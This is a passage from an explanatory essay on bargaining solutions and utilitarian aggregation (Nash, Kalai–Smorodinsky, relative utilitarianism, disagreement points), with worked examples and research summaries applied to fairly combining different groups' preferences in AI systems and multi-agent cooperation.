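The second step multiplies the republic's utility by a huge number, because the republic could gain only a leaf by controlling the slug, and shrinks the slug's utility, because the slug could gain a galaxy. A later post, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, interprets the unit as what a party would pay to move from the default to controlling every decision.

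*Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* describes two solutions that rescale utilities in the same way. Equalising the rescaled utilities gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, while maximising their sum gives a "relative utilitarian" rule. Peitler's alternative to the Nash solution also maximises a sum of rescaled utilities. For A and B, this sum is largest at x = 3/4, where the utilities are 0.75 and 0.5.

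Armstrong argues that a party should prefer maximising the sum if it doesn't yet know whom it will meet. If it is equally likely to be in A's position or B's, the mutual worth solution gives it an average of 0.625, compared with 0.618 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Maximising the sum can never do worse on this measure, because it also maximises the average of the two positions. The advantage here is tiny, and it depends on the two positions being equally likely.

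The drawback is that a party may lose from the deal. If the only alternative to the default is (1/2, −1/4), the rule picks it, because the sum is positive. Armstrong accepts this because the party could equally have been on the winning side, and notes that nobody can lose more than the most they could have gained. In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai gives a stranger case. Suppose Alice owns 1.1 units of a resource and Carol owns 1, and both value every unit equally. Alice can gain at most 1 and Carol at most 1.1, so after rescaling, a unit counts for slightly more when Alice has it, and the sum is largest when she has everything. If Carol had started with slightly more than Alice, she would have received everything instead. Another commenter adds that Alice should therefore refuse a gift to both of them that would make Carol the richer one. Armstrong replies that such extremes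 come from assuming linear utilities, and that one could restrict the rule to outcomes that leave nobody worse off.

Treutlein rejects the solution, partly because rational agents will not join a compromise from which they expect to lose, given what they already believe about their position. Treutlein also doubts that maximising a sum is an advantage in itself, since every efficient outcome, including the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, maximises some weighted sum.

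Treutlein also rejects the argument from uncertainty, because the parties can bargain over their expected utilities. If two people don't know who will be A and who will be B, they can agree in advance on a division for each case. Their bargaining problem is then symmetric, and the Nash solution also gives whoever turns out to be A a share of 3/4. The Nash solution can therefore provide the benefit Armstrong wants when the uncertainty is real, without anyone having to accept an expected loss.

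### The solutions compared

Kıbrıs describes a family of rules, due to Po-Lung Yu, that also use the ideal point. They choose the feasible outcome closest to it. With ordinary straight-line distance, A gets 0.65 of the effort. The equal-area rule chooses the outcome for which the region of feasible outcomes one party would prefer has the same area as the region the other would prefer, which gives A 0.64. Under the Perles–Maschler rule, each party starts from its own best outcome and they make concessions in matched steps until they meet, which gives A 0.60. Each rule rests on a reasonable idea of compromise, but their results differ even in this simple problem.

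The table compares the main solutions. "Fallback" means that no party ends up below its disagreement utility. The utilitarian sum appears without any rescaling.

| Solution | Efficiency | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Independence | Individual monotonicity | Strong monotonicity | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Two parties only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
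| Egalitarian | Weak form | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes, except for ties | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mutual worth | Yes | Yes, except for ties | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### When the parties prefer different rules

The axioms might settle which rule to use if the parties didn't know how each rule would affect them, but A and B do know. A prefers the mutual worth solution, which gives A 0.75, followed by the Nash solution and then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. B ranks them in the opposite order, and both can defend their favourite on principle.

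Kıbrıs describes a game, studied by Eric van Damme, in which the parties name rules instead of outcomes. If the two rules conflict, the feasible set shrinks so that nobody can get more than their own rule gave them, and both rules are then applied to the smaller set. Suppose A names Nash and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A's rule gives A 0.667 and B's rule gives B 0.618, so these become the new maximums. The Nash solution stays the same because it satisfies independence, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives B 0.597, because B's ideal has fallen further than A's. Further rounds bring the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution closer to the Nash solution. Van Damme showed that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash.

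This supports the Nash solution only if the parties accept the procedure, and B has a reason not to. In *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, Tatur asks instead which norm is easiest for a society to sustain when people can deviate from it at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer may be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

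A developer who trains a single model can choose a rule, although the groups affected may object. Disagreement over the rule is more damaging when different developers train separate agents that later have to deal with each other. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where such agents follow incompatible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

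Their simplest test is a repeated game in which two players each choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They prefer different concerts, but both get nothing if they choose differently. The payoffs are asymmetric, so always choosing Bach gives the largest total, while always choosing Stravinsky is best for the worse-off player. Choosing the concert by a fair coin toss maximises the product. The second test is a grid game in which two agents must cooperate to collect some of the coins. Collecting these every time gives the largest total but benefits one agent more, so a rule that also rewards equality lets the other agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

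The team trained agents with two methods. In LOLA, each agent anticipates how the other will learn. In the second method, a form of tit-for-tat, each agent computes a pair of policies that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, follows its own policy and punishes a partner who deviates from theirs. The team then paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare measure and sharply when they had different ones. In the grid game, some tit-for-tat agents punished partners following another impartial rule because they mistook this for cheating.

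As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare measures. An agent starts with one measure and checks whether its partner is cheating or just following a different measure. It punishes cheating, but if the partner is following a different measure, it picks again at random from its own set. In the concert game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no measure in common. These agents knew each other's rewards exactly, but companies' negotiating agents usually would not.

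Flexibility can also put an agent at a disadvantage, because one that accepts either the largest total or a more equal outcome will always end up with the equal outcome when its partner accepts nothing else. Developers therefore have an incentive to make their agents stubborn, and two stubborn agents fail to cooperate. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation would give each agent 12 points. One agent insists on a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. If the other refuses, it will defect, which would leave both with 8. The post argues that the other agent should refuse, even though accepting would gain it one point, because any opponent who can read its code and see that it would accept 9 will never offer it 12.

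## Maximising a product of gains or a sum of utilities

The usual alternative to bargaining is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the outcome with the largest total. Its best-known justification is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem is about a planner who ranks outcomes on behalf of a group, such as an arbitrator, a government or an AI system. Harsanyi assumed that:

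- Each person has consistent preferences over lotteries, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes them.
- The planner's preferences over lotteries are consistent in the same way.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner, and if everyone prefers one of them, the planner does too.

It follows that the planner's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities, and the planner also values the toss at the average of the two outcomes' values. So whenever people's utilities are averaged, the planner's value must be too, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes) has this property. A product lacks it, because the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a product of 0, but a coin toss between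 them gives (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors corrected.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which member of the group they would turn out to be should treat every position as equally likely. But equal weights have no definite meaning until someone has chosen the units for each person's utility.

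For A and B, the total with equal weights is x + √(1−x). It peaks where √(1−x) = 1/2, so A gets 3/4 of the effort and the total is 1.25. If we double B's utility to 2√(1−x), the new total, x + 2√(1−x), falls as soon as A gets anything, so B gets all the effort. The Nash solution is x = 2/3 on both scales.

The egalitarian solution also depends on units, but it gives B less when B's numbers are larger, whereas the sum favours B. With fitted rewards, the sum therefore favours groups whose raters are consistent. If a policy can only mix the simulated raters' concise and technical styles, the sum always uses the concise style, because the concise group has the larger reward gap.

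With the right weights, a sum of utilities picks the same outcome as the Nash solution in any single problem, but the same weights can pick a different outcome when the problem changes. Suppose A and B now have two units of effort to divide, and the planner keeps the weights that gave A 2/3 and B 1/3 of a single unit. B still gets 1/3, because any further effort adds more to the weighted sum if it goes to A, and A gets the other 5/3. The Nash solution gives A 4/3 and B 2/3, so both get more than before.

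### Strictly preferring a coin toss

Peitler objects that the Nash solution tosses a coin for an indivisible item. Peitler and Schlag prove that the same objection applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When nobody gets the item without an agreement, both solutions pick the toss over giving the item to either person for sure. A planner whose preferences matched either solution would therefore strictly prefer the toss.

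Expected utility theory rules out preferring the toss to giving the item to either person. Its independence axiom requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The toss is an equal mixture of giving the item to the first person and giving it to the second. Preferring the toss to giving the item to the first person therefore implies preferring to give it to the second, and preferring the toss to giving it to the second implies the reverse, which is a contradiction. The argument needs only symmetry and efficiency, so it applies to most bargaining solutions.

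The conflict is limited. A planner who maximises the sum is indifferent between the toss and the two sure outcomes, so the planner may toss the coin but can't regard the toss as better than either outcome. The conflict does not arise for A and B, because x = 2/3 is a fixed division that a planner with suitable weights would strictly prefer.

### Relative utilitarianism

Peitler and Schlag's alternative is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 at their worst outcome to 1 at their best, then adds the rescaled utilities. Peitler also proposes this method for bargaining. Because of the rescaling, doubling the unit of B's utility has no effect.

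Peitler and Schlag derive the rule from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no reasonable way of combining preferences can meet two restrictions at once. The ranking of the available options must not depend on anyone's preferences about unavailable ones, and it must not depend on which options are available. They relax one restriction at a time, and both times get a sum of scaled utilities. If the ranking may depend on which options are available, the scale runs from each person's worst available option to their best. If it may depend on preferences about unavailable options, the scale covers everything that could conceivably happen.

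An example by the economist David Pearce illustrates why unavailable options can matter. Four of five children prefer x to y, because they get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If the planner also considers unavailable outcomes in which one of the other four dies, the planner can see that their preference for x is tiny.

Scaling each group's surplus from 0 to 1 can reverse a decision. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price reduces the students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000, which increases the total in dollars. The students' surplus could have been at most $40,000 and the adults' at most $245,000. Divided by these maximums, the students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and the adults' rises from 0.25 to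 0.33. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices.

For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag scale utilities over the outcomes that leave everyone at or above their fallback, so nobody loses from the agreement, but someone may gain nothing. In Treutlein's example, two of three players share a goal. If that goal gets a portion g, the scaled utilities are g, g and 1 − g. Their sum, 1 + g, is largest when the shared goal gets everything, whereas the Nash solution leaves a third for the other player.

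The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967, arguing that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets an item is fairer than giving it to one of them outright, because the toss gives both a chance. A planner who cares about this has a reason to violate the independence axiom. Peitler replies that a coin toss is a natural way to break a tie and stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Neither reason requires the planner to think the toss itself is better.

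The reply about ties works for one item and two people, but not for Treutlein's three players, where there is no tie to break. Relative utilitarianism gives the third player nothing, however often the decision comes up. For a model that answers millions of prompts, the rules differ mainly in whether such a minority ever gets the outcome it prefers.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as countries or companies, who build one machine to act for both but disagree about how the world works. He proves that an efficient policy must then change the parties' weights over time. At each step, the policy maximises

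w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that party 1's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions, and E₁ is party 1's expected utility according to its own beliefs. The party that predicts the observations better therefore gains influence. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, the weights stay fixed, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

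In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it will look red, and Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that it will look green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With fixed equal weights, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. Other fixed weights also leave at least one of them worse off than under this agreement.

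But at most one of them can be right. If the true chance of red is r, Alice gets 30r on average and Bob gets 30(1 − r). Their total is 30 whatever r is, compared with 40 if they split the cake. Alice does better than 20 only if r is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. The bet is efficient by their own beliefs, but no single forecast makes it better than splitting the cake for both of them. Peitler and Schlag mention that some authors weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences when beliefs differ. A developer deciding on behalf of users could do this and rely on a single set of forecasts, but two countries that must both consent may each insist on their own forecasts.

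Critch's theorem does not determine the starting weights. A policy that ignores Bob is also efficient, and Critch lists the parties' alternatives to an agreement as an open problem. A bargaining solution could determine the weights. If neither gets any cake without an agreement, the Nash solution over whole policies is the bet, which gives them 27 each. If Alice and Bob instead bargain after seeing the colour, the Nash solution is to split the cake, which gives them 20 each. So the result depends on whether they bargain once over the whole policy or separately over each decision.

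### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, find a similar problem when asking what someone should do if unsure which moral theory is true. The bargaining parties are the moral theories. Each theory's utility is how good an option is according to that theory, and its exponent in the Nash product is the person's credence in it. They compare maximising this product with maximising expected moral value, which is the sum of the theories' utilities weighted by credence.

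In one example, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate to reducing extinction risk or to homeless people. The utilities are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny makes both choices together, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to both theories. If she treats them as separate problems, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 for both theories. Maximising expected value leads to the first outcome either way, because each theory's utilities add up across the two choices. The same problem would arise for a developer who applied the Nash solution to each prompt separately. Two groups that care about different topics could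 each concede the topics that matter less to them, but only if they bargain over all the topics at once.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss a donor, James, who wants to split a budget between poverty and animal welfare because he is unsure which matters more. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause, maximising expected value either means giving everything to one cause or makes every split equally good. The Nash solution can justify a split because the Nash product penalises unequal results between theories. But it doesn't penalise ordinary risk, so a suitably weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole budget ranks equally well. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the toss.

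The bargaining approach has two advantages. It doesn't require a common scale for different theories, and it is less "fanatical": a theory with tiny credence is less likely to determine the decision just because it assigns enormous value to some outcomes. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a million does not change the Nash solution. But an unfavourable disagreement point can still let a theory with 1% credence determine the decision. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected value, while the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which of the two approaches is better.

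Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend bargaining in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They divide a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, then allow trades between the theories. Suppose Jane has 60% credence that deworming is five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40% credence in the reverse. Maximising expected value sends all her money to deworming. In their model, no trade would be better according to both theories, so 60% goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. They consider this the better answer and note that large philanthropists already divide their money in roughly this way.

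### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the two rules against people's judgments. Participants read about three groups of equal size and three health policy proposals, then picked the proposal that was the "best compromise". Each proposal brought every group a benefit, such as a shorter wait for an appointment, a cheaper visit or more years of life.

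In the main set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Maximising the product and maximising the sum led to different proposals in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios (0.8%). The researchers used 18 scenarios where the two rules gave different results and 11 where they gave the same result. Each of four conditions had 102 participants. One group saw an area chart, in which the proposal with the largest sum covers the largest area. Another saw a volume chart, in which the proposal with the largest product is the largest box. A third group saw both charts, and the fourth saw neither. The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule.

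| Charts shown | Matched the product, when the rules disagreed | Matched the sum, when the rules disagreed | Matched both, when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The product did best among people who saw the chart designed to illustrate the sum, so the charts did not simply steer people towards the rule they depicted. But people without charts seem to have struggled with the numbers, since only 42% of their answers matched the proposal that both rules favoured, and random guessing would give 33%.

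In the main scenarios, with equal groups and only these three values, the rules strictly disagree only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, which the sum favours, and the other gives everybody 51, which the product favours. The egalitarian solution would also favour 51 for everybody, so a preference for equality would explain these answers just as well. Moore and colleagues address this with other comparisons. The product also did better than the sum when they drew the benefits at random from 1 to 101, where the two rules disagreed about 17% of the time. It did better than both a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and sums with a penalty for inequality.

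All participants were adults in the United States, and the researchers told them exactly how much each group would gain. The researchers also asked for the best compromise, which may have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept. Asking which proposal does the most good might have produced different answers. The experiment supports the product of gains as a model of what people mean by compromise, but it doesn't show that a developer ought to use it.

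### Agreeing on norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that the people affected by AI systems should negotiate norms for each role the systems play, and that the systems should not aim to satisfy combined preferences at all. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others.

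One reason Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give is that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, most may say yes, although many of them might think it wrong on reflection. If most annotators don't notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare utilities between people, or that a developer with commercial and national interests would build a system that serves everyone impartially.

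A defender of bargaining can accept that utilities are hard to compare. This is a problem for summing utilities, but not for the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which need no such comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory. If they are right, one premise of Harsanyi's theorem fails, and a planner may strictly prefer the coin toss after all.

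Negotiating norms is also a form of bargaining, because the parties want different norms but can all gain from agreeing on some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on bargaining theory to suggest that an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to a fair starting position. They also suggest that AI systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. To work out such an agreement, a developer needs something like a bargaining solution that chooses among whole sets of norms.

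This answer is weaker where people's values are incommensurable, because bargaining solutions require each party to have a utility for every outcome. Bargaining also doesn't filter out prejudiced preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow stricter conditions on a fair agreement, such as requiring that nobody could reasonably reject the grounds for it. For the copyrighted stories, they suggest giving copyright holders a veto. A bargaining theorist could represent that veto by setting the disagreement point so that the model does not copy the stories if there is no agreement.

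## How the disagreement point decides the outcome

So far A and B have both had a fallback of zero. Suppose instead that A would get a utility of d without an agreement, while B would still get nothing. The Nash solution now maximises (x − d)√(1−x), which peaks where 2(1 − x) = x − d. A's share is then

x = (2 + d)/3.

A fallback of 0.4 therefore raises A's share from 0.667 to 0.8 and cuts B's from 0.333 to 0.2, although neither the parties' preferences nor the possible divisions have changed. In effect, A first takes the 0.4 it could have had anyway, and the parties split the remaining 0.6 in the old ratio of two to one.

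The table shows A's share under four rules when one or both parties have a fallback of 0.4.

| Rule | Neither has a fallback | A has 0.4 | B has 0.4 | Both have 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.473 | 0.640 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.771 | 0.464 | 0.637 |
| Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.822 | 0.385 | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian sum | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The three bargaining solutions differ by at most 0.09 in any column, but moving the fallback of 0.4 from B to A changes A's share by at least 0.3 under each. A developer's choice of fallback can therefore matter much more than the choice of rule. The utilitarian sum does not depend on the fallback, so maximizing it can leave a party with less than its fallback.

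The Nash solution depends less on how high the fallbacks are than on how they compare. If A and B each start with half the utility that the solution gives them, so that the disagreement point is (0.333, 0.289), the solution stays at x = 2/3. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* uses this property as its main axiom, requiring the solution to stay the same when the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. The axiom makes Nash's independence condition unnecessary for characterizing the Nash solution. The property also lets the parties sign an interim deal that gives each the same fraction of its expected gain, without affecting the final agreement.

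Interim deals in a different ratio do affect the outcome. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, describes two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. If they fought over it, seven euros would go on costs such as lawyers' fees, the sibling with the better lawyer would get two, and the other would get one. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions split the seven saved euros equally, giving the siblings 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would first secure their two euros and one euro, then face a new dispute over the remaining seven, in which the better lawyer is again twice as effective. If they repeat this until nothing is left to dispute, the stronger sibling gets 6.67 euros and the weaker 3.33, because the better lawyer now affects the division of all ten euros instead of only the first three. Esteban and Sákovics have in mind parties who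 keep dealing with each other after talks fail, as neighbouring countries do.

Real negotiators respond less to fallbacks than the theory predicts. When two people divide money they value linearly, the Nash solution gives a person 50 cents more for every extra dollar of fallback. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) gave subjects unequal, randomly drawn fallbacks and told both sides what they were. The subjects responded only about half as much as predicted, both to their own fallback and to their opponent's. A developer who computes the Nash solution therefore rewards good fallbacks more than these subjects did.

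### Who else gains from a better fallback

In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), William Thomson showed that the best-known rules, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, never give a party less when its fallback rises and everything else stays the same. He also considered a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain. With two parties and an efficient rule, the first property already guarantees this. With three or more parties, the egalitarian solution meets the stronger requirement, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not.

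Treutlein's example of three players, two of whom share a goal, shows how the Nash solution fails. When all three have a fallback of zero, the shared goal gets a portion of 2/3. If one of the two allies has a fallback of 0.5 instead, the Nash product becomes (g − 0.5) × g × (1 − g), where g is the shared goal's portion, and g rises to 0.789. The other ally gains just as much, although its own fallback is still zero.

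That seems unobjectionable, since the allies want the same thing. The egalitarian solution avoids this only by wasting utility. It gives everyone a gain of 1/4, for utilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. The ally without a fallback drops from 0.5 to 0.25, even though pursuing the shared goal to the extent of 0.75 would give that ally 0.75 without making anyone worse off.

Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, requires that when one party's fallback rises and another's falls, no bystander gains more than the first party or loses more than the second. With three or more parties, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this condition together with continuity, weak efficiency and a guarantee that nobody falls below their fallback. Under the condition, a better fallback for one party makes all the others lose the same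 amount, as in the example, where both lose 1/4. The condition relies on comparing utility gains between people. Bossert defends this by arguing that arbitrators make such comparisons all the time, but fitted rewards do not support them.

### Uncertain fallbacks

The parties may not know what would happen without an agreement. Suppose B's fallback is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, and A's is 0. If the parties wait to find out B's fallback and then apply the Nash solution, A's expected utility is 0.570 and B's is 0.652. If they settle at once, using B's average fallback of 0.2, A gets 0.580 and B gets 0.648. A therefore wants to settle at once and B wants to wait.

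*Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) deals with this kind of problem. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes the axiom behind that work, disagreement point concavity. It requires that every party do at least as well by settling early on the basis of expected payoffs as by waiting. The Nash solution violates this axiom because B does better by waiting.

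The egalitarian solution always satisfies it. The two agreements that the parties would reach after waiting each give everyone the same gain over the fallback that applies. Their average is feasible, because the feasible set is convex, and it gives everyone the same gain over the average fallback. The best outcome with equal gains over the average fallback must be at least as good. In *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, Chun (2021) uses several axioms about uncertain fallbacks to derive a family of two-party rules that includes both the egalitarian and the Nash solutions, so uncertainty alone does not rule out the Nash solution.

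Bossert and Peters consider cautious parties, who judge a rule by the smallest gain it might give them. They prove that a rule is efficient for such parties only if it is efficient in the ordinary sense and a change of fallback never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The Nash solution also fails this test. Moving a fallback of 0.4 from A to B raises A's gain from 0.4 to 0.473 and lowers B's from 0.447 to 0.326. A developer who cannot tell which group has the better fallback therefore has some reason to prefer equal gains, but only if the groups' utilities are comparable.

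### What happens while nobody agrees

"No agreement" can mean that the parties keep arguing, that the talks collapse, or that one party leaves for a better offer elsewhere. Models of the negotiation process can help show which of these matters. In Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts or refuses and makes a counter-proposal one period later. Delay makes both players worse off. In the simplest version, a unit of utility next period is worth δ now, where δ is less than one.

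A player should accept any offer that is at least as good as waiting to make the next proposal. Suppose A always proposes x for itself, and B always proposes to give A a share of y. B makes A just willing to accept by setting y = δx, and A does the same to B by setting √(1−x) = δ√(1−y). Solving these equations gives

x = (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

If δ is 0.9, A proposes 0.701 for itself, and B accepts immediately. If δ is 0.99, A proposes 0.670. As delays become negligible, the proposal approaches 2/3. This is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the utilities A and B get in this model if they argue forever.

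Both parties are equally patient here, but in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), the more patient player does better. When two players divide a pie that both value linearly and make offers very frequently, a player who discounts the future at 5% a year gets two thirds of the pie against one who discounts at 10%.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare models of two reasons for settling, impatience and the fear that negotiations will break down. Both models lead to the Nash solution in the limit if the analyst chooses the right disagreement point for each. When the parties settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they receive during an impasse, such as strike pay and the profits of a half-idle factory. When they settle because they fear a breakdown, it is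 what they would receive after one.

An outside option, which a party can take by walking away, works differently from a disagreement payoff. When two equally patient players divide a dollar and exchange offers very quickly, each gets half unless one of them could get more than half elsewhere. That player then gets exactly what the option is worth. An option worth 40 cents changes nothing, because the other player knows that leaving would mean giving up 50 cents. An option worth 60 cents brings its owner 60 cents. Using these options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution would have given predictions of 70 and 80 cents.

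The same distinction applies to A and B. If A receives 0.4 throughout an impasse, it gets 0.8 of the effort. If A receives nothing during an impasse but could leave for an alternative worth 0.4, it gets 0.667, the same as with no alternative. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this prediction performed well against the conventional method, which treats outside options as disagreement payoffs. The prediction assumes, however, that players can leave only after refusing an offer themselves. If a player can also leave as soon as the other side refuses, for example by hanging up the phone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave works.

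When groups bargain over a language model, a rival company's product is an outside option, and it should affect the bargain only if a group would really switch to it. The language model that people have to use while a dispute continues is closer to income during an impasse. Models of negotiation can't establish that a fallback is fair, but they show that a developer who specifies a disagreement point should be able to name the event it represents.

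### The status quo and equal slices

When the bargain is about how AI systems should treat a whole society, there may be no actual negotiation that could break down, so somebody has to choose the disagreement point. The status quo is an obvious candidate because no agreement would then leave anyone worse off than they were, but it favours people who are already doing well. If the current division of effort gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, no agreement can change it, because all the effort is already used and giving B more would leave A worse off.

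Growth reduces this advantage but does not remove it. If the effort doubles to two units, the Nash solution gives A 1.48 units, or 74% of the total, when the old division is the disagreement point, compared with 67% when the disagreement point is (0, 0). The parties also have to decide whether "status quo" means that present conditions stay the same or that current trends continue, and they may disagree about where those trends lead.

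Setting the disagreement point by giving each party an equal share of the resources, to use as it likes, seems fairer. The parties then look for improvements on that point. This approach favours parties that can achieve their aims alone. For A and B, equal shares give utilities of 0.5 and 0.707, which is already on the Pareto frontier, so the bargain ends with x = 1/2.

A team that built a "moral parliament" tool, which divides a budget between different moral worldviews, ran into this problem. At first, the default was for each worldview to spend its own share of the budget. Because there was often an option that suited each worldview particularly well, they all preferred the default to any change, so the Nash solution was simply the default. A shared project must meet a demanding condition to improve on such a default. Suppose two worldviews split a budget of 1 unit equally, and each values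 money spent on its favourite project at 1 per unit and money spent on the other's favourite at nothing. The default gives each a utility of 0.5, so putting the whole budget into a shared project helps both only if each values that project more than half as much as its favourite.

The team also tried a neutral value of zero as the default. This produced compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred their own share to spend. A team member concluded that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the default, and that real bargains could be rare for plausible defaults. Anyone content with the default has disproportionate bargaining power.

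Ending the requirement of unanimous consent would remove a contented minority's power to block change. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) studies a legislature whose members receive different payoffs if negotiations break down. When everyone must agree, a member with a better fallback expects a better result. When a smaller majority is enough, a better fallback can lower a member's expected payoff, because the others can leave out members who demand more. A society that uses majority voting to overrule a contented minority therefore gives up the guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than they would be without an agreement.

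### The worst possible world

If the fallback is bad enough for everyone, almost any agreement improves on it. One way to ensure this is to use the worst possible world as the disagreement point, but that choice can reverse which of two agreements is selected. A member of the moral parliament team gave an example with two worldviews. Under worldview 1, the suffering of all other people matters in proportion to its amount, while under worldview 2, one's own locality matters and immense suffering elsewhere does not.

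| Fallback | Gains from option A | Product | Gains from option B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 10) | 20 | (4, 6) | 24 |
| Worst possible world | (10,002, 12) | 120,024 | (10,004, 8) | 80,032 |

Option B has the higher Nash product, 24 to 20, when gains are measured from the status quo, but option A has the higher product, about 120,000 to 80,000, when they are measured from the worst possible world. In both cases, worldview 1 prefers B by 2 units and worldview 2 prefers A by 4. The result changes because the Nash solution depends on percentage differences in gains. Measured from the status quo, choosing B over A doubles worldview 1's gain. Measured from the worst possible world, it raises that gain by only 0.02%, while choosing A over B raises worldview 2's gain by half.

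This fallback therefore favours worldviews that would lose little if bargaining failed. Worldview 1 loses influence because the worst world is catastrophic by its standards, and it would have had more influence if it gave less weight to distant suffering.

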